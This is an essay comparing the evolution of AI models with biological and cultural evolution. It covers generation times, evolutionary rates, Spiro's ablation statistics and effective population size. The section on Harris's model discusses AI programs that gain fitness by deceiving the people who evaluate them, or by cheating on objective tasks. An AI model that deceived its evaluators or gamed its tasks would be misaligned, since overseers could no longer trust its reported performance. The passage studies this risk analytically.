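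A bigger problem is that a release interval is a generation time only if each model is the parent of the next. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, and Anthropic probably did not make one from the other in that time. Developers rarely publish which of their models share a base model, and the estimate depends heavily on this. If GPT-5.1 descended from GPT-5, GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.1 and so on up to GPT-5.6, that makes five generations with an average length of 67 days. But if OpenAI made all five models from GPT-5's weights, they would be siblings and count as one generation. GPT-5 would have been 98, 126, 210, 260 and 336 days old at their releases, so the formula for T would give 206 days.

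A model's release date also comes some time after its real origin, which is the end of training. If the delay stays about the same across models, it doesn't affect the intervals.

Companies often use "generation" for a longer interval. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable 5 as the start of the company's fifth model generation. The first Claude came out in March 2023, so by this count Anthropic has taken about ten months per generation. OpenAI took 392 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6, and has averaged about 20 months per whole-number version since its first GPT in 2018.

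### Counting by other units

Generation time is much shorter if each smaller update counts as a generation. OpenAI offers developers a model called chat-latest, which it regularly replaces with the newest version from ChatGPT. OpenAI lists four of these versions between 5 May and 6 August 2026, an average of 31 days apart.

Fine-tuning can be faster still. Since 20 November 2026, Google Cloud has let customers fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its "continuous tuning" option lets them further train a model that has already been tuned. A customer with a small dataset could plausibly produce a new generation every day. In a training run, engineers might save a checkpoint every hour. An agent that revises its own instructions or code could do so every few minutes. The last three rows of the following table use round numbers like these, which are illustrative rather than measured.

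| What counts as one generation | Generation time | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole version number (GPT-5 to GPT-6) | 392 days | 0.9 |
| Flagship release | about 70 days | 5 |
| ChatGPT snapshot | 31 days | 12 |
| Fine-tuning of a fine-tuned model | 1 day (assumed) | 365 |
| Saved checkpoint | 1 hour (assumed) | 8,760 |
| Self-revision by an agent | 10 minutes (assumed) | 52,560 |

The fastest clock in the table runs more than 50,000 times as fast as the slowest, and twice as fast as *E. coli* dividing at its fastest. A count of AI generations therefore means little without a stated unit.

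The fast units fit the evolutionary sense of "generation" less well. Checkpoints in an ordinary training run don't compete with one another. A customer's fine-tuned model rarely influences the next Gemini. An agent's revisions to its own instructions don't change its weights, and most of them probably disappear when the task ends. If agents that rewrite themselves began to persist, copy themselves and compete, they would form a population with a generation time of minutes, and estimates based on flagship releases would be of little use for predicting how fast it could evolve.

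### A release interval beside a bacterial generation

The most important frontier models are currently replaced about every 70 days. That is much shorter than a human generation, but in that time *E. coli* in rich broth could divide about 5,000 times and fruit flies could go through five generations.

At 70 days per generation, the 30 generations in which snowflake yeast can evolve would take almost six years, and the 70 generations of the dairy yeast would take more than 13. The 3,000 generations it took to evolve the large clusters would last 575 years. A variant with a 1% advantage spreads through *E. coli* in 13 days, but at this pace it would take 177 years. The GPT line went through at most seven steps between August 2025 and November 2026.

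A large number of generations therefore can't explain how quickly AI has changed in calendar time. Much of microbial evolution comes from the slow accumulation of small advantages, but flagship models have had too few generations for this to have a noticeable effect. If these models have changed a great deal in a few years, the change from each generation to the next must have been very large by biological standards.

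The *Pseudomonas* experiment is the one case where the numbers look similar, because ten release intervals add up to only about two years. But its ten generations were generations of groups. The AI equivalent would be a whole set of cooperating models, or a partnership between people and AI, that produced offspring of its own. Rainey grants that human–AI pairs have no such lineages yet, so they have not completed even one generation of the kind that matters most for a transition.

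## How much changes in one generation

A bacterium may differ from its parent by a single copying error, while a new flagship model can differ from its predecessor in size, training data and architecture. A trait that grows by 1% per generation needs 70 generations to double, but a lineage that changes more per generation can double it in one.

### Darwins and haldanes

Biologists have two standard units for the pace of evolution. The darwin measures proportional change per million years:

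rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the trait's average values at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Because the formula uses logarithms, a 5% increase counts equally for a mouse and an elephant.

The haldane measures change per generation, in units of how much members of the population normally vary:

rate in haldanes = (mean of ln x₂ − mean of ln x₁) / (s × number of generations)

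where s is the standard deviation of ln x, pooled across the two samples. Suppose a lizard species grows from an average of 100 mm to 105 mm in 1,000 years. That is about 49 darwins. If a generation takes two years and s is 0.05, the average has moved by about one standard deviation in 500 generations, or 0.002 haldanes. This would be slow but not unusual, since most measured rates are below 0.1 haldanes according to *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*.

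The standard deviation has to be pooled, because dividing each average by its own sample's standard deviation can create a large false change. Geiger, Sanchez-Villagra and Lindholm (2023) reported in *Correction* that they had made this mistake in a study of house mice. If the later lizards in the example were slightly more varied, with a standard deviation of 0.055, the same mistake would make them appear to have shrunk by more than seven standard deviations.

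Neither unit suits frontier AI very well. The haldane has the advantage of counting generations, but it requires variation within each generation, and there is none to measure when a company releases one flagship model at a time. The darwin requires a quantity that can keep multiplying, such as length. Many AI tests have a maximum score of 100%, so a model that scores 60% can't double its score.

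### Rates fall as the interval grows

The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich found that measured rates of evolution depend heavily on how long the measurement lasts. *Fluctuating selection* expresses his rule as

R = a tᶻ, with z close to −1

where R is the rate in darwins, t is the elapsed time and a is a constant. *Fluctuating selection* gives this as a good description for intervals of up to ten million generations. If z is exactly −1, the rate halves whenever the interval doubles, so the total change stays the same. *Remarks on rates of evolution and time scaling* (2024) puts it more concretely: in fossils, changes over a hundred years are about as large as changes over a hundred thousand. A 5% change comes to 488 darwins over the shorter interval and 0.5 over the longer one. On even longer timescales z moves towards −½, which is what biologists would expect if traits wandered at random.

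Part of the explanation is that evolution often reverses. A beak may get deeper in dry years and shallower in wet ones, so fast changes that show up in a short study largely cancel out over a long one. Most traits also have limits, because an animal much too large or small for its way of life leaves fewer offspring. Once a trait reaches its limit and stops changing, its average rate of change falls as the period measured gets longer.

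Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, argued that natural selection works from one generation to the next, so biologists should measure rates on that scale and take the length of the interval into account. The same caution applies to AI, because a year of either AI progress or finch evolution would look fast beside a million years of fossils.

### Culture compared with biology

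AI models are products of human culture, so the pace of cultural change is a useful reference point. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates for animal bodies. The artefacts were mostly archaeological finds from North America, such as arrowheads, pottery, pipe stems and houses. The rates averaged 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animal bodies.

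These averages mix rates measured over short and long intervals, so Perreault fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two over equal intervals. Both rates fall as the interval lengthens, but cultural rates fall more slowly.

| Interval | Typical rate for animals (darwins) | Typical rate for artefacts (darwins) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 month | 76,104 | 76,104 |
| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 |
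| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 |

Over 1,000 years, these rates amount to a change of about 6% for an animal trait and 42% for an artefact. Perreault also calculated rates per generation, using 20 years for humans and leaving out fossils, whose generation times are uncertain. Culture still changed faster at every interval. He may have underestimated the rate of cultural change, because archaeologists who find a sudden change in pottery often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or other people moved in.

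In 2020, Lambert, Leroi and colleagues found instead that modern culture and animals changed at about the same pace. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they analysed 17,094 songs from the US charts, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. They tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and how often novels dealt with grief, then compared them with long-term studies of Darwin's finches, two moth species and a snail. About a quarter of the cultural traits tended to return to an average, according to ZME Science, as guitar rock does when listeners have gone without it for a while.

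Much of the disagreement is about which generation time to use. Perreault objected in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the animals in the newer study have generations of about a year. He thinks culture should be compared with a species that lives as long as humans do, and by that standard a song that evolves as fast as a moth is evolving very quickly. Leroi agreed that even the slowest cultural traits evolve faster than human biology. But he regards a song's offspring as the songs it inspires, which take about a year to write and release, so he considers a moth a fair comparison.

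Both can be right because they divide by different generation times. The choice would matter just as much for AI, since a 20-year human generation contains about 104 release intervals of 70 days.

The two studies also looked at different things, and neither included computers. Leroi told Inside Science that computers would almost certainly prove to evolve very fast. Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, corresponds to 347,000 darwins. Perreault's line for artefacts gives about 14,500 darwins over two years, so chips change about 24 times as fast as a typical artefact. His fastest single rate was higher, at 614,969 darwins for iron and steel arrowheads in Saskatchewan, but such bursts don't usually last. If transistor counts kept doubling at the same pace for 50 years, their rate would still be 347,000 darwins, while the line for artefacts would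 have fallen to about 2,100. AI hardware is therefore more unusual for how long it has kept up its pace than for its speed in any one year.

### How much a choice can pass on

When a flagship model changes a lot in one generation, selection may account for very little of the change. Suppose a company trains eight candidates and keeps the best. That choice conveys at most three bits of information, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of eight. Picking one of n candidates conveys at most log₂ n bits, and less if some candidates were more likely to win from the start.

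The information conveyed by a choice grows slowly with the number of candidates. Choosing the best of a thousand conveys about ten bits, and choosing the best of a million conveys about 20. If OpenAI had chosen the best of eight candidates at each of the seven steps from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, those choices would have conveyed at most 21 bits, fewer than a computer normally uses to store three letters. With a thousand candidates at each step, the total would be about 70 bits, or about nine letters.

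This limit applies only to the information added by choosing a candidate. The eight candidates may already contain an enormous amount of information, most of it shared because they trained on similar data. Engineers can also examine individual mistakes, work out what caused them and design the next model differently, so they can add much more information than a selector who only keeps or discards candidates.

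Training supplies far more information than selection. If a model predicts the next token from 100,000 possibilities, the right answer could convey up to 17 bits by the same formula. Most text is fairly predictable, so the real figure is much lower. At an assumed one bit per token, the 36 trillion tokens used to train the parent model in Hintze's copying experiment would supply 36 trillion bits. A small model's weights can hold far less than that, but still vastly more than 70 bits.

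### Learning that survives a generation

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, used a similar contrast to explain the sudden rise of human civilisation. He thinks this rise had a cause that AI development lacks. He was arguing against people who expect AI to go through a "sharp left turn", an abrupt jump in ability, and whose reasons include the jump in human abilities after a very long period of slow genetic evolution.

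In Pope's account, everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only its genes reach the next generation, and selection changes them slightly. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, and none of them are passed on genetically. Humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reached later generations.

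Pope argues that AI developers don't have a comparable amount of wasted learning to recover, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of dividing it among millions of small models and then deleting them. OpenAI used small models to tune the training of GPT-4, but he doubts that the tuning used as much computing power in total as the final run.

Developers discard what earlier models learned whenever they start a flagship from random weights. Pope argues that even perfect reuse of that learning would add little, because each leading model uses many times more computing power than the last. If the factor were ten, all the earlier models in the line together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest one.

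The main reply is that Pope's account of human history may be wrong. Animals already had ways around the genetic bottleneck. Young animals imitate their parents, who also pass on microbes, hormonal signals and altered surroundings, such as a beaver's dam. Critics therefore doubt that evolution would have missed such a large and easy gain. Something else may have caused the human jump. For example, culture may have become an evolutionary process of its own, in which ideas such as controlling fire spread from person to person and gave people new uses for their ability to learn. If the cause is unknown, it could also be present in AI development.

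Pope concedes that AI progress could speed up quickly if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own training data. Critics point out that both activities resemble human culture, since each generation would improve what the next one learns from.

The reply weakens Pope's forecast more than his comparison of rates. His numbers are very rough, because he treats one brain update as about equal to one generation of selection, and the fraction that culture preserves is a guess. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of about 100,000 for genetic evolution to be as fast as culture. For AI, the amount of change per generation likewise depends on how much of one model's learning reaches the next. A fine-tuned model keeps nearly all of it, while a new flagship model gets only what passes through data and design.

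### What happens when engineers change one part

In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) tried to measure the effects of individual design changes using 935 ablation experiments from 161 papers published between 2014 and 2024. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or alter one part of a model and test it again. Spiro compared the results with the effects of mutations in organisms.

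| | Harmful changes | Beneficial changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, major changes (568 experiments) | 68% | 13% |
| φ6, a virus that infects bacteria | 72% | 4% |
| Brewer's yeast | 60% | 3% |
| Fruit flies | 52% | 3% |
| Humans | 55% | 5% |

A major change means removing a whole component. Minor changes, such as adjusting a setting, were harmful only 51% of the time. Spiro gives the beneficial share in organisms as 1–6%, although all eight organisms in the comparison fall between 3% and 5%. The effects in AI and organisms also looked similar overall, with many small effects and a few very large ones. Spiro concludes that AI and life face similarly shaped problems, and that engineers find improvements more often because they don't search blindly.

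This is hard to test because mutations occur at random, whereas researchers choose to remove the parts they find interesting, often to show that a new component is worth having. An ablation also removes parts from a finished design. If the score improves, the researchers had added something unhelpful, which is different from a new idea succeeding. The 13% therefore doesn't measure how often a change from one flagship to the next will help.

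Spiro's data collection is also a problem. Claude Sonnet, an AI model, extracted 795 of the 935 experiments from papers, and 15.3% of those were beneficial. Spiro collected the other 140 by hand, and none of them were beneficial. Spiro attributes the difference to the hand-collected set containing only removals, while the model's set also included substitutions that improved performance. But the 13% figure is for removals. If the 140 are among the 568 major changes, about 17% of the removals Claude extracted were beneficial, compared with none of those Spiro collected. Either the two sets came from very different papers or some of the extracted results are wrong.

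The biological data are weak too. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the eight organisms, a virus and *E. coli* (a single gene), and generated artificial samples for the other six from published summaries. Spiro also acknowledges that errors deliberately introduced into ordinary software have a similar spread of effects, so the apparent match in shape may be a general property of things built from many parts rather than specific to evolution.

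Spiro also counted 14 features that different research groups had invented independently between three and five times. Five of these features were invented five times, including attention, which lets a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and gating, which controls how much information passes through. Attention and gating still had four origins each when Spiro counted only inventions in different fields by people with no co-authors in common. Spiro treats the counts as upper limits because researchers read one another's work, so a feature that appears in several lineages may have spread between them, as a useful gene sometimes does among bacteria.

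Change also came in bursts. Spiro found 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024, an average of fewer than ten per year, but 16 appeared in 2017 and 19 in 2021. An average change per generation can hide a lot of variation like this.

### AIs that design their successors

People chose and tested nearly all of these changes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors, which they are already helping to do. He starts from a standard model of biological evolution:

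y(t + 1) = Q F y(t)

Here y lists the number of members of each type at generation t. F multiplies each number by that type's fitness, and Q contains the probabilities that a parent of one type has offspring of another.

When offspring are always the same type as their parents, average fitness can't fall. It rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. If half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. Mutation can cancel this gain. A type with very high fitness may even lose to a less fit one if most of its mutants do badly and most of the other type's mutants do fairly well.

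An AI system could design a successor that has little in common with it, so small, reversible mutations are a poor model of AI design. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs on an infinite tree, where each program branches into its possible successors and a lineage never returns to a program it has left. People control a program's fitness, which in this model is the computing power they give to its descendants, but not which successors it proposes.

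Fitness does not have to rise in this model. In the simplest case, the tree has no branches, so each program has exactly one possible successor. If every successor is worse than the program before it, fitness falls forever, because people have nothing else to choose.

Even with branches, a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success. Harris measures this success with the lineage exponent:

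g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

where Z(s) is the total size of the program's lineage s generations later. The exponent is the factor by which the lineage grows per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. A's lineage triples at once and then stays at 3. B's lineage stays at 1 for a generation, then doubles every time, so it reaches 4 after three generations and 512 after ten. The exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B, and B's lineage takes over.

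A descendant never has a higher exponent than its ancestor, because whatever the descendant's line achieves also counts towards the ancestor's line. Some branches lose their potential, and their share of the population shrinks towards zero.

Harris proves that fitness approaches its highest reachable value, provided that this value is finite, under a condition called η-locking. This condition requires every program to have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. For any fitness level slightly below the maximum, a program above that level eventually appears and leaves locked copies, whose numbers grow at a rate above that level. The rest of the population can't keep up because weaker programs grow too slowly and stronger ones keep losing a share of their offspring to the locked group.

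If each program has some chance of producing an offspring at least as fit as itself, long-run growth has a lower limit, but average fitness can still go up and down forever. If fitness has no limit, even locking doesn't prevent large numbers of useless programs from appearing repeatedly.

Stored weights make something like locking possible for AI. But a file that gets no computing power has no fitness in Harris's model, and companies usually retire old models. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the locked group would take to spread. If the group grew only 1% faster than everything else, it would take about 924 generations, the same as any other variant with that advantage.

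High fitness isn't necessarily good for people either. Harris considers programs that gain fitness both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. If the two contributions add together and programs inherit them independently, then under locking and with limited fitness, evolution pushes both to their maximum. He suggests basing rewards on performance in objective tasks instead of on human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tasks, but they would gain nothing from deceiving human judges.

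Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its lineages can't merge, borrow code or react to one another, although AI developers borrow constantly. The equation also tracks expected numbers, which leaves out chance. If η is 0.1, a million programs with one offspring each will produce close to the expected 100,000 locked copies. But if five companies each produce one new model, there is a 59% chance that none of the new models will be locked.

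## Running copies, lineages and effective population size

A frontier model may have a million running copies, but only a few companies make such models, so it isn't obvious which number to use to estimate how much chance affects their evolution. Biologists have the same problem with oysters and bacteria, which they handle by calculating an effective population size.

### Developers, models and copies in 2026

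Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a database of the computing power available to AI developers, covers the five US developers that had the most in 2025–2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI also regards the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers, because their models compete globally even though the labs have less computing power. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* covers China's six leading firms, so a generous count of frontier developers is eleven.

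The number of model families is similar. In early December 2026, the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, came from eight developers, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Five other developers, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Alibaba and Amazon, have families of their own, which makes thirteen. You can't tell from a family name how many times the company started training from scratch, though. For example, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.3 Flash could be two separate models or two versions of one.

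Counting large training runs gives a higher figure. Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's records to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. In June 2025, its *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations. Both figures are running totals, so they include models that developers have since replaced.

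A few products have most of the users. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants by number of users, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). By time spent in apps, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together had nearly 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT alone had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026.

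OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly software developers, make very different choices. In the week to 22 November 2026, one DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens, or 31%. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) warns against reading this as a global market share, because OpenRouter's data leave out the AI companies' own apps and services.

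Companies don't publish the number of copies they run, and outside estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had enough chips for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and divided that by the tokens needed to do one person's daily work. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since they cover different sets of chips and define a worker differently.

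Another approach is to estimate how many conversations could run at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considered Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Running a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests. At 35 tokens per second for each user, that would support 14 million to 570 million simultaneous conversations.

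One copy of the weights can serve many users at once, so there are fewer running copies than conversations. The chips in this estimate fill about 48,000 racks. If each rack held one copy of a large model, there would be 48,000 copies, each serving up to about 12,000 people. Smaller models need fewer chips, and if each chip held one copy, there would be 3.4 million. The number of running copies could be anywhere from tens of thousands to several million. Epoch AI expects the capacity to run them to grow 3.4-fold each year.

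Microbes far outnumber running copies of AI models. One millilitre of a dense *E. coli* culture contains about a billion cells, and common estimates for all the bacteria and archaea on Earth are around 10³⁰. Roughly one *E. coli* division in a thousand introduces a mutation. A billion dividing cells therefore produce about a million mutants per generation, while a million copies of a model produce none.

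### The Wright–Fisher population

Biologists compare real populations by measuring each against the same imaginary one, the Wright–Fisher population, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. It always has N members, and there is no migration. All members reproduce at the same time and then die. There is no mutation or selection, so each member of the new generation has a parent chosen at random from the old generation, and the same parent can be chosen more than once.

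In a population of ten, each parent has one offspring on average. But a parent's chance of not being picked in any of the ten draws is 0.9¹⁰, so about 35% of parents have no offspring, while 26% have two or more. A trait can therefore disappear by chance, even if it does its carriers no harm. Drift is stronger in smaller populations because each draw makes up a larger share of the next generation.

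The effective population size, Ne, is the size of the ideal Wright–Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one. In the 1950s the geneticist Peter Buri measured it directly by keeping more than 100 separate populations of 16 fruit flies each. They drifted as fast as ideal populations of 11.5 flies.

Effective population size (Ne) can be far smaller than census size. One estimate for Pacific oysters puts Ne at a millionth of the census size. An oyster can release millions of eggs, but nearly all the young die, so a few lucky parents may produce most of the next generation. For humans, Ne is about 10,000, compared with a census of almost 8 billion. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, suggest that the low human Ne may reflect times when there were far fewer people.

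### The chance of sharing a parent

In lines that reproduce asexually, as models do when engineers copy and retrain them, the simplest way to find Ne is to pick two members of a generation and work out the chance that they had the same parent. In a Wright–Fisher population of ten, that chance is one in ten. In general it is 1/N, so Ne is the reciprocal of the chance. If there are many successors and they descend from the available parents in shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then

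Ne = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Suppose the next generation of AI models descends from six current ones in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The chance that two successors both come from the first model is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Adding the same product for the other five gives 0.275, the chance that two successors share a parent. The effective population size (Ne) is the reciprocal of that, about 3.6. It would be 6 if all six models had equal shares.

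The calculation doesn't use the number of running copies. Ne would be 3.6 whether each model ran on a single computer or one of them had a billion copies, unless those copies led to that model having more successors.

When there are few successors, the result differs slightly because the two models compared must be different. With 20 successors, the shares above give the parents 8, 6, 2, 2, 1 and 1 each. Of the 190 possible pairs, 45 share a parent, which makes Ne 4.2 instead of 3.6.

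Models that never become parents don't add to Ne either. Deffner and colleagues worked out that, in cultural learning, if N people learn a skill from R randomly chosen role models, Ne equals R. Similarly, if engineers trained 1,000 models and each of the next 1,000 descended from a random one of the same five, Ne would be 5. Unreleased models at AI companies therefore reduce drift only to the extent that engineers build on many of them.

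### Populations that change in size

If the size of a population changes from one generation to the next, its long-run Ne is approximately the harmonic mean of the sizes, which is the number of generations divided by the sum of 1/N. For sizes of 10, 10 and 2,

Ne ≈ 3 / (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/2) ≈ 4.3

For generations of 10, 10 and 2, the harmonic mean is 4.3 and the ordinary average is 7.3. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to small generations, which lose variation that later growth doesn't restore. In a Wright–Fisher population, the chance that two random members carry different variants is multiplied by 1 − 1/N in each generation. After these three generations, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 40%, of its starting value. A constant population of 3.8 would lose the same amount, so the harmonic mean is a little too high here, but the approximation is very good for larger populations.

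Deffner and colleagues compare cultural diversity in two populations. One has 1,000 members but fell to ten members ten generations ago, and the other has always had 500. If one in ten acts of learning produces something new, they expect about 41 different variants in the larger population, whose effective population size (Ne) is only about 92, and 223 in the smaller one.

Frontier AI has mostly been growing. Models of cultural evolution usually hold population size constant, but *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* questions this for technologies such as agriculture, which change the size of the population that uses them. AI is similar because successful models attract money that pays for more models. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose about 29-fold, from 7.18 trillion tokens in late November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later.

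When a population grows, two measures of Ne can differ widely. The inbreeding effective size is based on how often individuals share a parent, and the variance effective size on how far the frequency of a trait is likely to move in one generation. Suppose two models, one with a certain habit and one without, have 1,000 successors between them, each with a randomly chosen parent. Any two successors have an even chance of sharing a parent, so the inbreeding effective size is 2. But the share with the habit will stay close to 50%, as it would in a population of 1,000, so the variance effective size is 1,000. An industry that expands quickly from a few models can therefore have very concentrated ancestry while its traits hardly drift.

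### When every model has one successor

While a population stays the same size, the two versions agree, and both follow from how unequally its members reproduce:

Ne = (N − 1) / σ² ≈ N / σ²

Here σ² is the variance in the number of offspring per parent. If ten developers each replace their current model with exactly one successor, every parent has one offspring and the variance is zero. This form of the equation then gives an infinite Ne, which means there is no drift between developers, however few there are.

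| Offspring of ten models | Variance | Ne |
|---|---|---|
| Each has one | 0 | Infinite |
| One has none, one has two, the rest have one | 0.2 | 45 |
| Three have none, three have two, the rest have one | 0.6 | 15 |
| Five have none, five have two | 1 | 9 |
| Eight have none, two have five | 4 | 2.25 |
| Nine have none, one has ten | 9 | 1 |

An effective population size (Ne) above the census size is unusual but does occur in nature. Deffner and colleagues mention a mosquito species with a ratio of 3.69. When breeders ensure that every animal in a captive population leaves the same number of young, Ne is still only about twice the census size, because each parent passes on a random half of its genes. Copying a model's weights involves no such random sampling, so if every model leaves the same number of copies, chance has no effect on what is passed on.

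Ne among developers can therefore be small only if lineages die out, fork or spread by copying. If that happens rarely, Ne can be much larger than the number of lineages. Suppose there are ten lineages and five generations a year. In four of the generations every lineage replaces itself one for one, and in the fifth, one lineage dies out and another forks. The harmonic mean of Ne over the year is then 225.

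One-for-one replacement stops selection between developers as well as drift, because selection also depends on some parents leaving more offspring than others. Ten lineages replaced this way are therefore still not as good as 225 for evolution. A company with a better model may gain users and revenue, but its lineage remains one of ten as long as every rival keeps producing successors.

Chance still affects how models change within each company. If engineers train eight candidates and build the next model on one of them, Ne within that company is 1 for that step, and the next model inherits any traits the chosen candidate acquired by accident. If ten companies worked this way, each company's models would change partly by chance, and the differences between companies would persist.

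Replacement within a line is common. In the week to 1 November 2026, use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter fell to 14.9 trillion tokens, while use of its newer version, 1017, rose by 43% to 48.1 trillion. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜* (2026), a weekly review of token use, attributes much of that rise to customers switching from the old version, which they could do without changing any code. Most of them probably never compared the new model with its rivals. Such switches continue an existing line and leave the number of lines unchanged.

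Lineages can also fork. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines in 2025, and one of its Inkling models appeared in OpenRouter's figures in December 2026. At least in design, this is a new branch of an older lineage. Open weights make forking much easier; the Granite family on Hugging Face, for example, has 147 members. For the largest companies' flagships, one-for-one replacement still seems a more accurate description than a random draw of parents, so treating eleven developers as a Wright–Fisher population of eleven would probably overstate the drift between them.

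### When people choose the parents

In a Wright–Fisher population, chance determines how many offspring each parent leaves. Engineers usually have reasons for choosing one AI model over another, so effective population size (Ne) may not be meaningful for AI.

Effective population size (Ne) describes how some traits change but not others. Suppose a company has ten candidate models and bases all of its next models on the one that writes the best code. Three of the ten use unusually long sentences. If sentence length is unrelated to coding ability, there is a 30% chance that every new model will inherit the long sentences and a 70% chance that none will. The odds would be the same if the company had picked the parent at random, so Ne for sentence length is 1. Ne doesn't describe how coding ability changed, because the company chose the parent for that ability.

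When a useful mutation spreads, neighbouring genes on the same chromosome spread with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. This lowers the effective population size (Ne) for those neighbours. In bacteria that rarely exchange genes, the whole genome is inherited together, so strong selection on one gene can make it more random which variants of the other genes survive. A fine-tuned model likewise inherits its parent's weights as a whole. The more strictly engineers select for a few abilities, the fewer models become parents, and the more the traits that nobody checked depend on chance.

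The formula uses only the numbers of offspring, so a model with five successors has the same effect on Ne whether it was the best or merely belonged to the richest company. That is fine for a trait unrelated to which models were chosen to have successors, but using the same Ne to explain why coding ability improved would treat selection as drift.

Many traits fall between these extremes. For example, users might slightly prefer shorter sentences, or the methods that improve coding might also shorten them. Sentence length would then be partly under selection, and researchers would have to estimate how strong that selection is before working out how much drift remains.

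The Wright–Fisher model also leaves out lasting advantages. It draws each generation afresh, so a parent's success has no effect on how many offspring its own offspring have. A rich AI company, however, can keep its line going for many generations. If the same few lines keep leaving the most descendants, ancestry becomes concentrated faster than data from any single generation would indicate, and the long-run Ne is lower.

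The industry's short history also makes its Ne hard to estimate. Buri had more than 100 populations of flies. Deffner and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings and recorded who learned from whom over 300 generations. There is only one AI industry, and it has had very few generations. A complete family tree would show exactly how concentrated ancestry was in those generations, but it would be weak evidence about the next few. A single failed company or popular open-weight model could change the result completely.

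### Separate sizes for weights, data and design

Deffner and colleagues stress that each cultural trait has its own effective population size (Ne), which depends on how people pass the trait on. AI models inherit through weights, training data and design, and Ne can differ greatly between these in the same population. In the following example, ten companies each release one new model.

| Channel | Assumed ancestry of the ten new models | Ne |
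|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each company further trains its own previous model | Infinite |
| Training data | Text from older models comes from six of them, in the shares used earlier | 3.6 |
| Design | Seven models use one company's architecture, and three keep their own companies' | 2.1 |

Ne by weights cannot be calculated for a step in which companies start again from random numbers. It can be for small companies that fine-tune open models. If five of them built on one base model and five on another, Ne by weights would be 2.25, even if their products had ten different names.

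A model can have many parents by data, so the calculation compares pieces of training text instead of whole models. It uses the chance that the same older model wrote two pieces of AI-written training text, one from each of two new models. If models contributed text in proportion to their share of users in May 2026, Ne would be between 3.1 and 3.3, depending on how the smaller assistants divide the remaining 15.6%. With shares of chatbot sessions from September 2026 instead, Ne would be about 1.5.

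Neither figure is likely to be right for real training data. Companies filter the text they collect and have their own models write a lot of it, which would make their data less alike than these shares imply. But training data is the only route by which running copies could affect Ne, because a model with more running copies writes more text. Doubling the number of copies of every model would still leave Ne unchanged, since all the shares would stay the same.

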